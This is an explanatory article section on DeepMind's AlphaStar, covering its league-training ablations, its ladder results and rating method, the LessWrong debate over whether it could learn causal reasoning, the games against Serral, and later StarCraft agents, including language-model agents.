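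DeepMind's internal results suggest that the main agents did avoid going in circles. Across the league, DeepMind counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles (with win rates of at least 70%) that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and main exploiters did worse as training went on. The main agents also improved against 17 test agents from outside the league, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, such as an early rush with defensive cannons. But these results all come from games between programs, most of which had learned in the same way.

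### What each part contributed

DeepMind tested the parts of the method in a much smaller setup, with one map (Kairos Junction), Protoss on both sides, and runs of at most 10 billion steps. An agent in the full league got through that many in a little over two days. Unless the test was about the league itself, there were only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and prioritised opponents. DeepMind rated the results on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, with a bot that never acts at 0:

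| Agent | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy opponent | 418 |
| Built-in Elite opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| … with the penalty for drifting from imitation | 1,400 |
| … and with the human strategy summary z | 1,540 |
| … and with main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
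| … and with league exploiters too | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy opponent. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation agent when nothing kept it close to human strategies. Using the penalty and z to keep it close added another 520. Training with exploiters added 284 more, which by the paper's formula means the agent would win about two in three games against the one trained without them.

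Self-play alone reached a rating of 1,519, almost level with the mixture's 1,540, but the rating doesn't show most of its weakness against its own earlier versions. Averaged over training, an agent's worst win rate against any earlier version was 46% with self-play alone and 71% with the mixture. Fictitious self-play with equal shares forgot little, with a worst win rate of 69%, but reached a rating of only 1,143.

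The short runs do not show whether an agent without human data would have caught up after 44 days. DeepMind also rated the agents against opponents that included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which may favour agents that had trained against exploiters. But the differences are large, and the order makes sense.

### The computing power behind the league

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, and the league grew to almost 900 saved players. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each agent. Han and colleagues put the total at 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores and 192,000 simultaneous games.

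The league may need something like this scale to work. The Tencent team first copied it as closely as they could, with one main agent and four exploiters playing only Zerg, and processed training data at about a thirtieth of DeepMind's rate. The agents improved, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Matching the number of training steps DeepMind gave its exploiters would have taken more than ten days for each period. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never stopped training, so they gave it nothing new to learn from. Playing only one race may also have contributed, since it left fewer strategies to discover.

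### The test on Battle.net

In July 2019, Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited players in Europe to opt in to games against AlphaStar. They would not know when they were facing it, the normal matchmaking system would choose the pairings, and a loss would lower their rating as usual. Most players opted in. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

DeepMind tested the agents at three points: after imitation only (30 games per race), after 27 days in the league (60 games per race) and after the full 44 days (30 games per race). The agents played without a z, so they could choose their own strategies. Blizzard had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind had the agents play only on the four of the seven maps they had trained on, instead of retraining them. Human players can also exclude some maps, but they must accept at least four.

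The final agents won 61 of their 90 games:

| Race | Wins | Rating (MMR) | Share of ranked players below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

DeepMind based its statement that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on these figures. Europe had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 ranked above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range, but the Zerg agent was near the bottom of it, since the league has only about 200 places.

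DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself. It had spread the games over several accounts with different starting ratings, so the numbers that Battle.net displayed were of little use. Instead it took Blizzard's own model, in which a player rated r beats an opponent rated r_i with probability

P(win) = Φ((r − r_i) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and found the r that made the actual results most likely. If all the opponents had the same rating, winning 25 of 30 games would put an agent about 550 points above them, and winning 18 of 30 about 145 points above. As a check, DeepMind applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, when the average that Battle.net had reported was 6,336.

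The method is sound, but 30 games is a small sample. The same formula gives a standard error of roughly 130 to 160 points for each race. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg agent, but the gap between Terran and Zerg could easily be due to chance.

### How players found the accounts, and what the test left out

Players started looking for AlphaStar at once. Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, reported that they had picked out three accounts with "barcode" names, made of capital I's and lowercase l's that look alike on screen. Two of the accounts had won 53 of 60 games and the third had won 52. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players identified the accounts because all three had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays then showed actions that a human would find very hard or impossible.

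Recognising AlphaStar during a game was harder. Korzekwa says that Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, noticed only near the end of one game that his opponent was behaving oddly. AlphaStar lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost, and dropped workers into his base to fight.

According to the paper, the accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the 27-day test while the ratings were still rising, so those agents may have been better than their place in the top 0.5% suggests. For the final test, DeepMind regularly switched accounts.

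Anonymity kept the test fair in one respect, since people played their usual strategies instead of trying out tricks against a computer. But it also meant that few opponents could repeatedly exploit whatever the agent handled badly, as MaNa had in the live game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The rating formula treats every game as independent, so it cannot show such a weakness. AlphaStar's weights were fixed, so a trick that worked reliably against an agent would have kept working until DeepMind retrained it, whereas a human professional who lost to the same trick could prepare for it before the next match.

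The exploiters in the league were meant to find such weaknesses first, but they could find only what a program starting from human replays would discover in a day or two of training. To learn what people could find, DeepMind would have had to let them play the same agent many times, knowing it was AlphaStar. Jan Peters, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a similar point in Science Media Center Germany's *KI ist im Computerspiel StarCraft II besser als 99,8 Prozent der Spieler*. He thought it was far too early to call StarCraft solved, and said that more would be clear only once DeepMind had released the program and others had analysed it.

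## What AlphaStar was taken to show, and what followed to 2026

A few days after the *Nature* paper came out, the LessWrong user orthonormal (2019) argued in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* that AlphaStar was a real advance for reinforcement learning, but not toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind. Getting reinforcement learning to work at all in so large a game was new, and AlphaStar had to learn concepts such as "construct this building" or "stay out of that unit's range", instead of treating every action as a choice of where to click. But in orthonormal's view, AlphaStar hardly used strategy. It played each race with a few solid builds (planned sequences of buildings and units) and superb unit control, and the replays showed little creativity or response to the opponent's plans.

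### Fixed plans and the walled-in units

The post's explanation is that AlphaStar does no causal reasoning of the kind "if I do X, my opponent can answer with Y, so I should do X′". The league substitutes for this reasoning because when some agent starts to play Y, the agents that play X lose more often, and agents that play X′ replace them. The result can look like foresight, but it covers only the answers that some agent in the league tried. In the post, orthonormal argued that covering as many answers as human players consider would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

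In the post's main example, a Terran agent trapped the units it was producing inside a ring of its own factories. It destroyed one of the factories, when it could have lifted it out of the way, and began rebuilding it before the units had left. One badly placed building usually does little harm, but the layout of the whole base matters a great deal in an attack, so a player who cannot think through the consequences will tend to lay out the base badly.

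One commenter suspected that the game was played by the agent that had only imitated humans, which would not have been trained to recover from such a mistake. Another found that the replay came from the middle of training, after 27 days in the league. The first commenter then admitted to overestimating how much reinforcement learning had improved the agent, and expected the final version to make the same kind of mistake.

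Other observers saw similar weaknesses. Korzekwa, watching suspected AlphaStar games that summer, saw it block itself into its own base and stick with a failing strategy. Raza Sekha, a professional player, described a game it lost to an unusual army of only aircraft. Joshua Hayward, then the top British player, said it often failed to make the most efficient strategic decisions.

The post also offers a reason why the Zerg agent was the weakest. Playing Zerg well requires a lot of scouting and adapting, and the league's Zerg agents settled on early attacks that are easy to stop when expected. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against Zerg opponents that played for the late game, and did worse against human Zerg players than against humans playing other races.

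Readers corrected the post on scouting, pointing out that AlphaStar did check for incoming attacks and moved its army to meet them. One commenter at first thought that it never looked for the opponent's buildings, which is what players usually mean by scouting, but withdrew this after watching Vinyals and TLO discuss replays on a StarCraft talk show. Vinyals and TLO showed AlphaStar looking for a Lair, the building that unlocks more advanced Zerg units, but also said that it was worse at scouting than at other things and that this held back the rest of its play. Another reader suspected that AlphaStar did not know how to use what it saw, since its builds came from human games.

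The post also claims that AlphaStar practically never beat the top few players. A commenter who had watched all its games against Grandmasters put its win rate in them at about 55%. Both could be true, since AlphaStar could have been competitive in Grandmaster league and still have lost to the best players there.

### Whether training can produce causal reasoning

The post's most disputed claim was that known reinforcement learning architectures could never achieve genuine causal reasoning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which training could eventually find. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. It normally searches ahead through possible moves, but without search its policy network still plays about as well as a professional, even in positions that never came up in training.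 He asked how this differed from the reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacked.

Others answered that AlphaGo Zero had used search during training, so its network had learned indirectly from many hypothetical games. StarCraft has too many actions and too much hidden information for this kind of search. Christiano thought that search made training perhaps ten times faster but did not change what the network could learn. He was willing to bet that AlphaStar's method could produce similar play in Go, without search, using less than ten times the computing power.

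One commenter objected that search also prepares a program for tricks that serious players never try against one another because they are always refuted. Christiano replied that AlphaGo Zero trained only on positions from games it had played. He agreed, though, that an agent that copies human games will play well only in the kinds of situations those games contain, and that self-play can widen the range. AlphaStar's exploiters had much the same purpose, but the walled-in units suggest that large gaps remained in that range.

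Christiano thought the big questions were how large a network would have to be to compete with a human, and whether one could train it by imitation instead of expensive reinforcement learning. His best guess was that it would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters (adjustable weights). The Nature version used 55 million to play, so even the low end of his range was about 18,000 times larger. By then he and orthonormal disagreed mostly about cost. In reply, orthonormal accepted that an agent could in principle learn to reason this way, but thought it would be prohibitively expensive with current architectures and expected that someone would have to invent a better one.

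Some readers had drawn a different conclusion from the January version, that StarCraft did not require planning after all. One had assumed that a program would need to plan and imagine alternatives in such a complicated game, and now wondered which other tasks only seem to require this. Another cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that a program's success or failure at such games would teach nothing, because enough training data turns any problem into pattern recognition. Korzekwa left open whether AI could now do long-term planning and basic game theory, or whether some tasks that appear to require these things do not, at least at a high level.

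The comparison with people is less clear than this suggests. Professionals in a tournament also rely heavily on rehearsed builds and reflexes, as several commenters pointed out, and do most of their thinking between matches. AlphaStar started from human games, so people had already done much of the planning behind its builds.

AlphaStar's most discussed original idea was to build more workers than usual, apparently as insurance against raids. This has not caught on either. Nearly two years later, a commenter counted about a thousand games in the GSL, a leading Korean league, and knew of none in which a professional had copied the idea for that reason.

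DeepMind suggested in January 2019 that league training, which looks for the strategies least likely to go wrong, might help make AI systems safe and robust. A LessWrong reader objected that "going wrong" here means losing the game, and that finding an agent that is hard to beat does not help anyone specify the right goal. Another reader worried that people were dismissing the wins as mere speed and precision, even though a system with weak strategy and perfect execution could still be dangerous.

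### The games against Serral, and whether DeepMind had given up

At the end of October 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar was the first AI to reach the top league of a major esport "without any game restrictions". Silver told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point". In the post, orthonormal took this to mean that DeepMind knew it would need another breakthrough to match its success at Go, and had decided to "throw in the towel" while appearing to claim victory.

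Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, could play against AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019, as Mamiit reported in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. AlphaStar played under the same limits on speed and camera as the Nature version. One of its opponents was Joona Sotala, known as Serral, the Finnish Zerg player who had won the 2018 world championship. AlphaStar won four games against him and lost one.

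According to a later update by orthonormal, AlphaStar played three of the five games as Protoss, its strongest race, and won them with excellent economic play and unit control. It often attacked with several Disruptors at once, which is very hard for a human. But it left gaps between its buildings that let Zerg units in to kill workers, and in one game it lost a whole army because it built the wrong units. As Zerg, it narrowly won with an early attack that Serral had seen coming. As Terran, it lost, and kept producing units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to late-game ones. One would expect this if the league's Zerg agents had never learned to play a long game.

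The 4–1 result is hard to interpret because of the playing conditions. One commenter noted that Serral had played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and that being world champion is little evidence of how well someone plays against AI. A streamer at the same event, also without a warm-up or his own equipment, beat AlphaStar 7–3. The commenter thought the streamer had largely worked AlphaStar out by the end and would have won over 90% of another hundred games. The 90% is a guess, but AlphaStar could not adapt to a human who improves over ten games, and the anonymous Battle.net test could not measure that weakness.

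After the Serral games, orthonormal withdrew the claim that DeepMind was giving up, because DeepMind had returned with a more polished program, but kept the rest of the assessment. In the 2020 review of LessWrong's best posts, orthonormal endorsed it again and extended it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Silver's remark was nevertheless a fair guide to what DeepMind did next. Its main later StarCraft paper, *AlphaStar Unplugged*, treats the game as a benchmark for learning from recordings.

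### Agents that built on AlphaStar

Researchers outside DeepMind tried to get similar results with less computation. Tencent's TStarBot-X (2020) failed with a close copy of AlphaStar's league, but became competitive with expert human players after the team added new kinds of exploiters and hand-written rules to guide the search for strategies. In the same year, Wang and colleagues described StarCraft Commander (SCC), an agent that beat Grandmasters in test matches and top professionals at a live event, using about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation.

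*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents without the league, using only recorded human games. The best of them won 90% of games against DeepMind's original imitation agent. An agent can therefore play much better by learning which recorded decisions led to wins than by only copying them.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that AlphaStar's three types of agent made training much more expensive, and lists several attempts to improve the league. The attempt by Huang and colleagues bears most directly on the LessWrong debate. They gave exploiters specific goals, and trained agents to infer the opponent's plan so that they would respond to it. They report training a stronger agent than AlphaStar with a small fraction of the computing power. If that is right, AlphaStar's poor reactions were partly due to its league, and a better league could reduce them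 without a new theory of causal reasoning.

Self-play has also done well in a simpler strategy game with hidden information, Generals.io. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent topped the game's public ladder in all ten weekly standings after its release and won 946 of 1,147 games. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. Generals.io is much less complicated than StarCraft, but those 256 games are a better test of skill against humans than AlphaStar had, because they gave a strong player plenty of chances to find a weakness.

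### Language models at the controls

Since 2023 much of the new work on StarCraft II has used language models, which read a text description of the game and choose commands. Most of these agents play against the game's built-in opponents, which have ten difficulty levels. From level 8 the computer gets unfair help, such as extra vision. Level 7 is the strongest without such help, and *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) identifies it as Elite, the opponent that AlphaStar's imitation agents beat in about nine games out of ten.

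| Agent | Language model | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextStarCraft II (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo | 12 of 20 games | – | – |
| TextStarCraft II (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 8% | – |
| EpicStar | GPT-4-Turbo | 75% | – | – |
| EpicStar | GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 30% | – |
| JEV-Star | GPT-6 with JEV | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Wu and Hu (2026) present EpicStar in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*. EpicStar stores moments from games that a rule-based bot won and retrieves similar ones during play. The paper's title is out of date for current systems, because the newest model in the paper is GPT-4o, from 2024.

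*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides the work between two models. JEV, a fast model, picks a command from a list, usually in under half a second, and GPT-6 sets longer-term goals about once a minute. JEV alone failed to beat even level 2 within 20 minutes. It never built a second base, because the list offered one only when the agent could already afford it, and JEV kept spending the money on other things. GPT-6's plans reserved money for the base and set conditions for starting and ending attacks. The combined system won all four games at levels 5 to 7, for about $3.71 a game, and lost its only game at level 8, where it never ordered an attack.

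This is close to the reverse of AlphaStar. GPT-6 kept to an economic plan without any training on the task, but the combined system won only seven of 105 small battles. Ordinary game code chose where to put buildings, so the system could not repeat AlphaStar's most embarrassing mistake. Ma and colleagues point out that they improved other parts of the software at the same time, so the results may not be due to the planner alone. The system's four wins were all on one map against a built-in bot, which is far below Grandmaster level.

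AlphaStar's games ran continuously. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes StarCraft II, the game pauses while the language model thinks, which removes the time pressure that made AlphaStar's speed controversial.

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) comes closest to testing what orthonormal said was missing. Its agent proposes an action, uses a trained model to predict what will follow, and then revises the action. This brought win-rate gains of 30%, 15% and 30% at levels 5, 6 and 7. Asking "what if" seems to help in StarCraft, and a network can learn to do it from data.

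### AlphaStar and the training of language models

AlphaStar's training closely resembles that of today's language models. Both start by imitating people and continue with reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitation produced. Vinyals, who became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models, described the same two stages in language-model training on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2024.

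Language-model training does not necessarily descend from AlphaStar. AlphaGo had already combined imitation with reinforcement learning in 2016. OpenAI researchers published a language-model version of the drift penalty in September 2019, a month before the *Nature* paper, and drew on earlier work on generating music and dialogue. The clearest documented borrowing went from language research to AlphaStar. AlphaStar's transformer came from machine translation, and its mechanism for selecting units came from pointer networks, which Vinyals and others had introduced in 2015 as a variant of the sequence models used for language.

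The people who worked on AlphaStar are a more definite link to later AI systems. Vinyals works on Gemini, and Igor Babuschkin, the second author of the *Nature* paper, co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which he left in August 2025. Silver has argued for less imitation of humans. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, write that language models gained breadth from human data but lost earlier game-playing agents' ability to discover things for themselves. AlphaStar fits that argument poorly, because it could barely play without human data.

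### The forecasts, and the debate in 2026

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2021 an agent would beat the top StarCraft II players at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. In early 2019, Korzekwa asked a stricter question about when an agent with only screen pixels, and human speed and reactions, would be very clearly better than the best humans. The median answer was two years. He had 20 usable responses, mostly from friends and colleagues, so his survey shows little more than what some interested people thought.

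No published agent had met either standard by December 2026. AlphaStar never played from pixels, and the language-model agents above read text or structured data. But progress on an easier version of the task had been faster than forecast. In 2017 David Churchill, who ran a StarCraft bot tournament, expected a bot to need five years to beat a human, and AlphaStar beat TLO 16 months later. Scientific American quoted another researcher, Jon Dodge, who had not expected play at the Nature version's level for another couple of years. The stricter forecasts probably failed largely because the laboratory best placed to fulfil them stopped trying, so their failure is weak evidence about how hard the task is.

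Musk revived the idea in November 2025, when he proposed that xAI's Grok 5 play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok would view the monitor through a camera, have no access to the game's data, and be limited to human reaction times and clicking speeds. These terms would have prevented most of the complaints about AlphaStar. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, had accepted, but by early December 2026 there were no reports that the match had taken place.

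In the LessWrong argument, orthonormal's description of how AlphaStar played has held up well, and the Serral games supported it. The claim that known methods could never yield causal reasoning has held up poorly. Language models trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning now prove theorems and find faults in software, which largely requires working out what would follow if something were different. These models use transformers, as AlphaStar did. Christiano was right that copying people would achieve a lot, although human text contains a great deal of explicit reasoning, while StarCraft replays contain only the resulting clicks. His estimate of model size is harder to check because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish their parameter counts.
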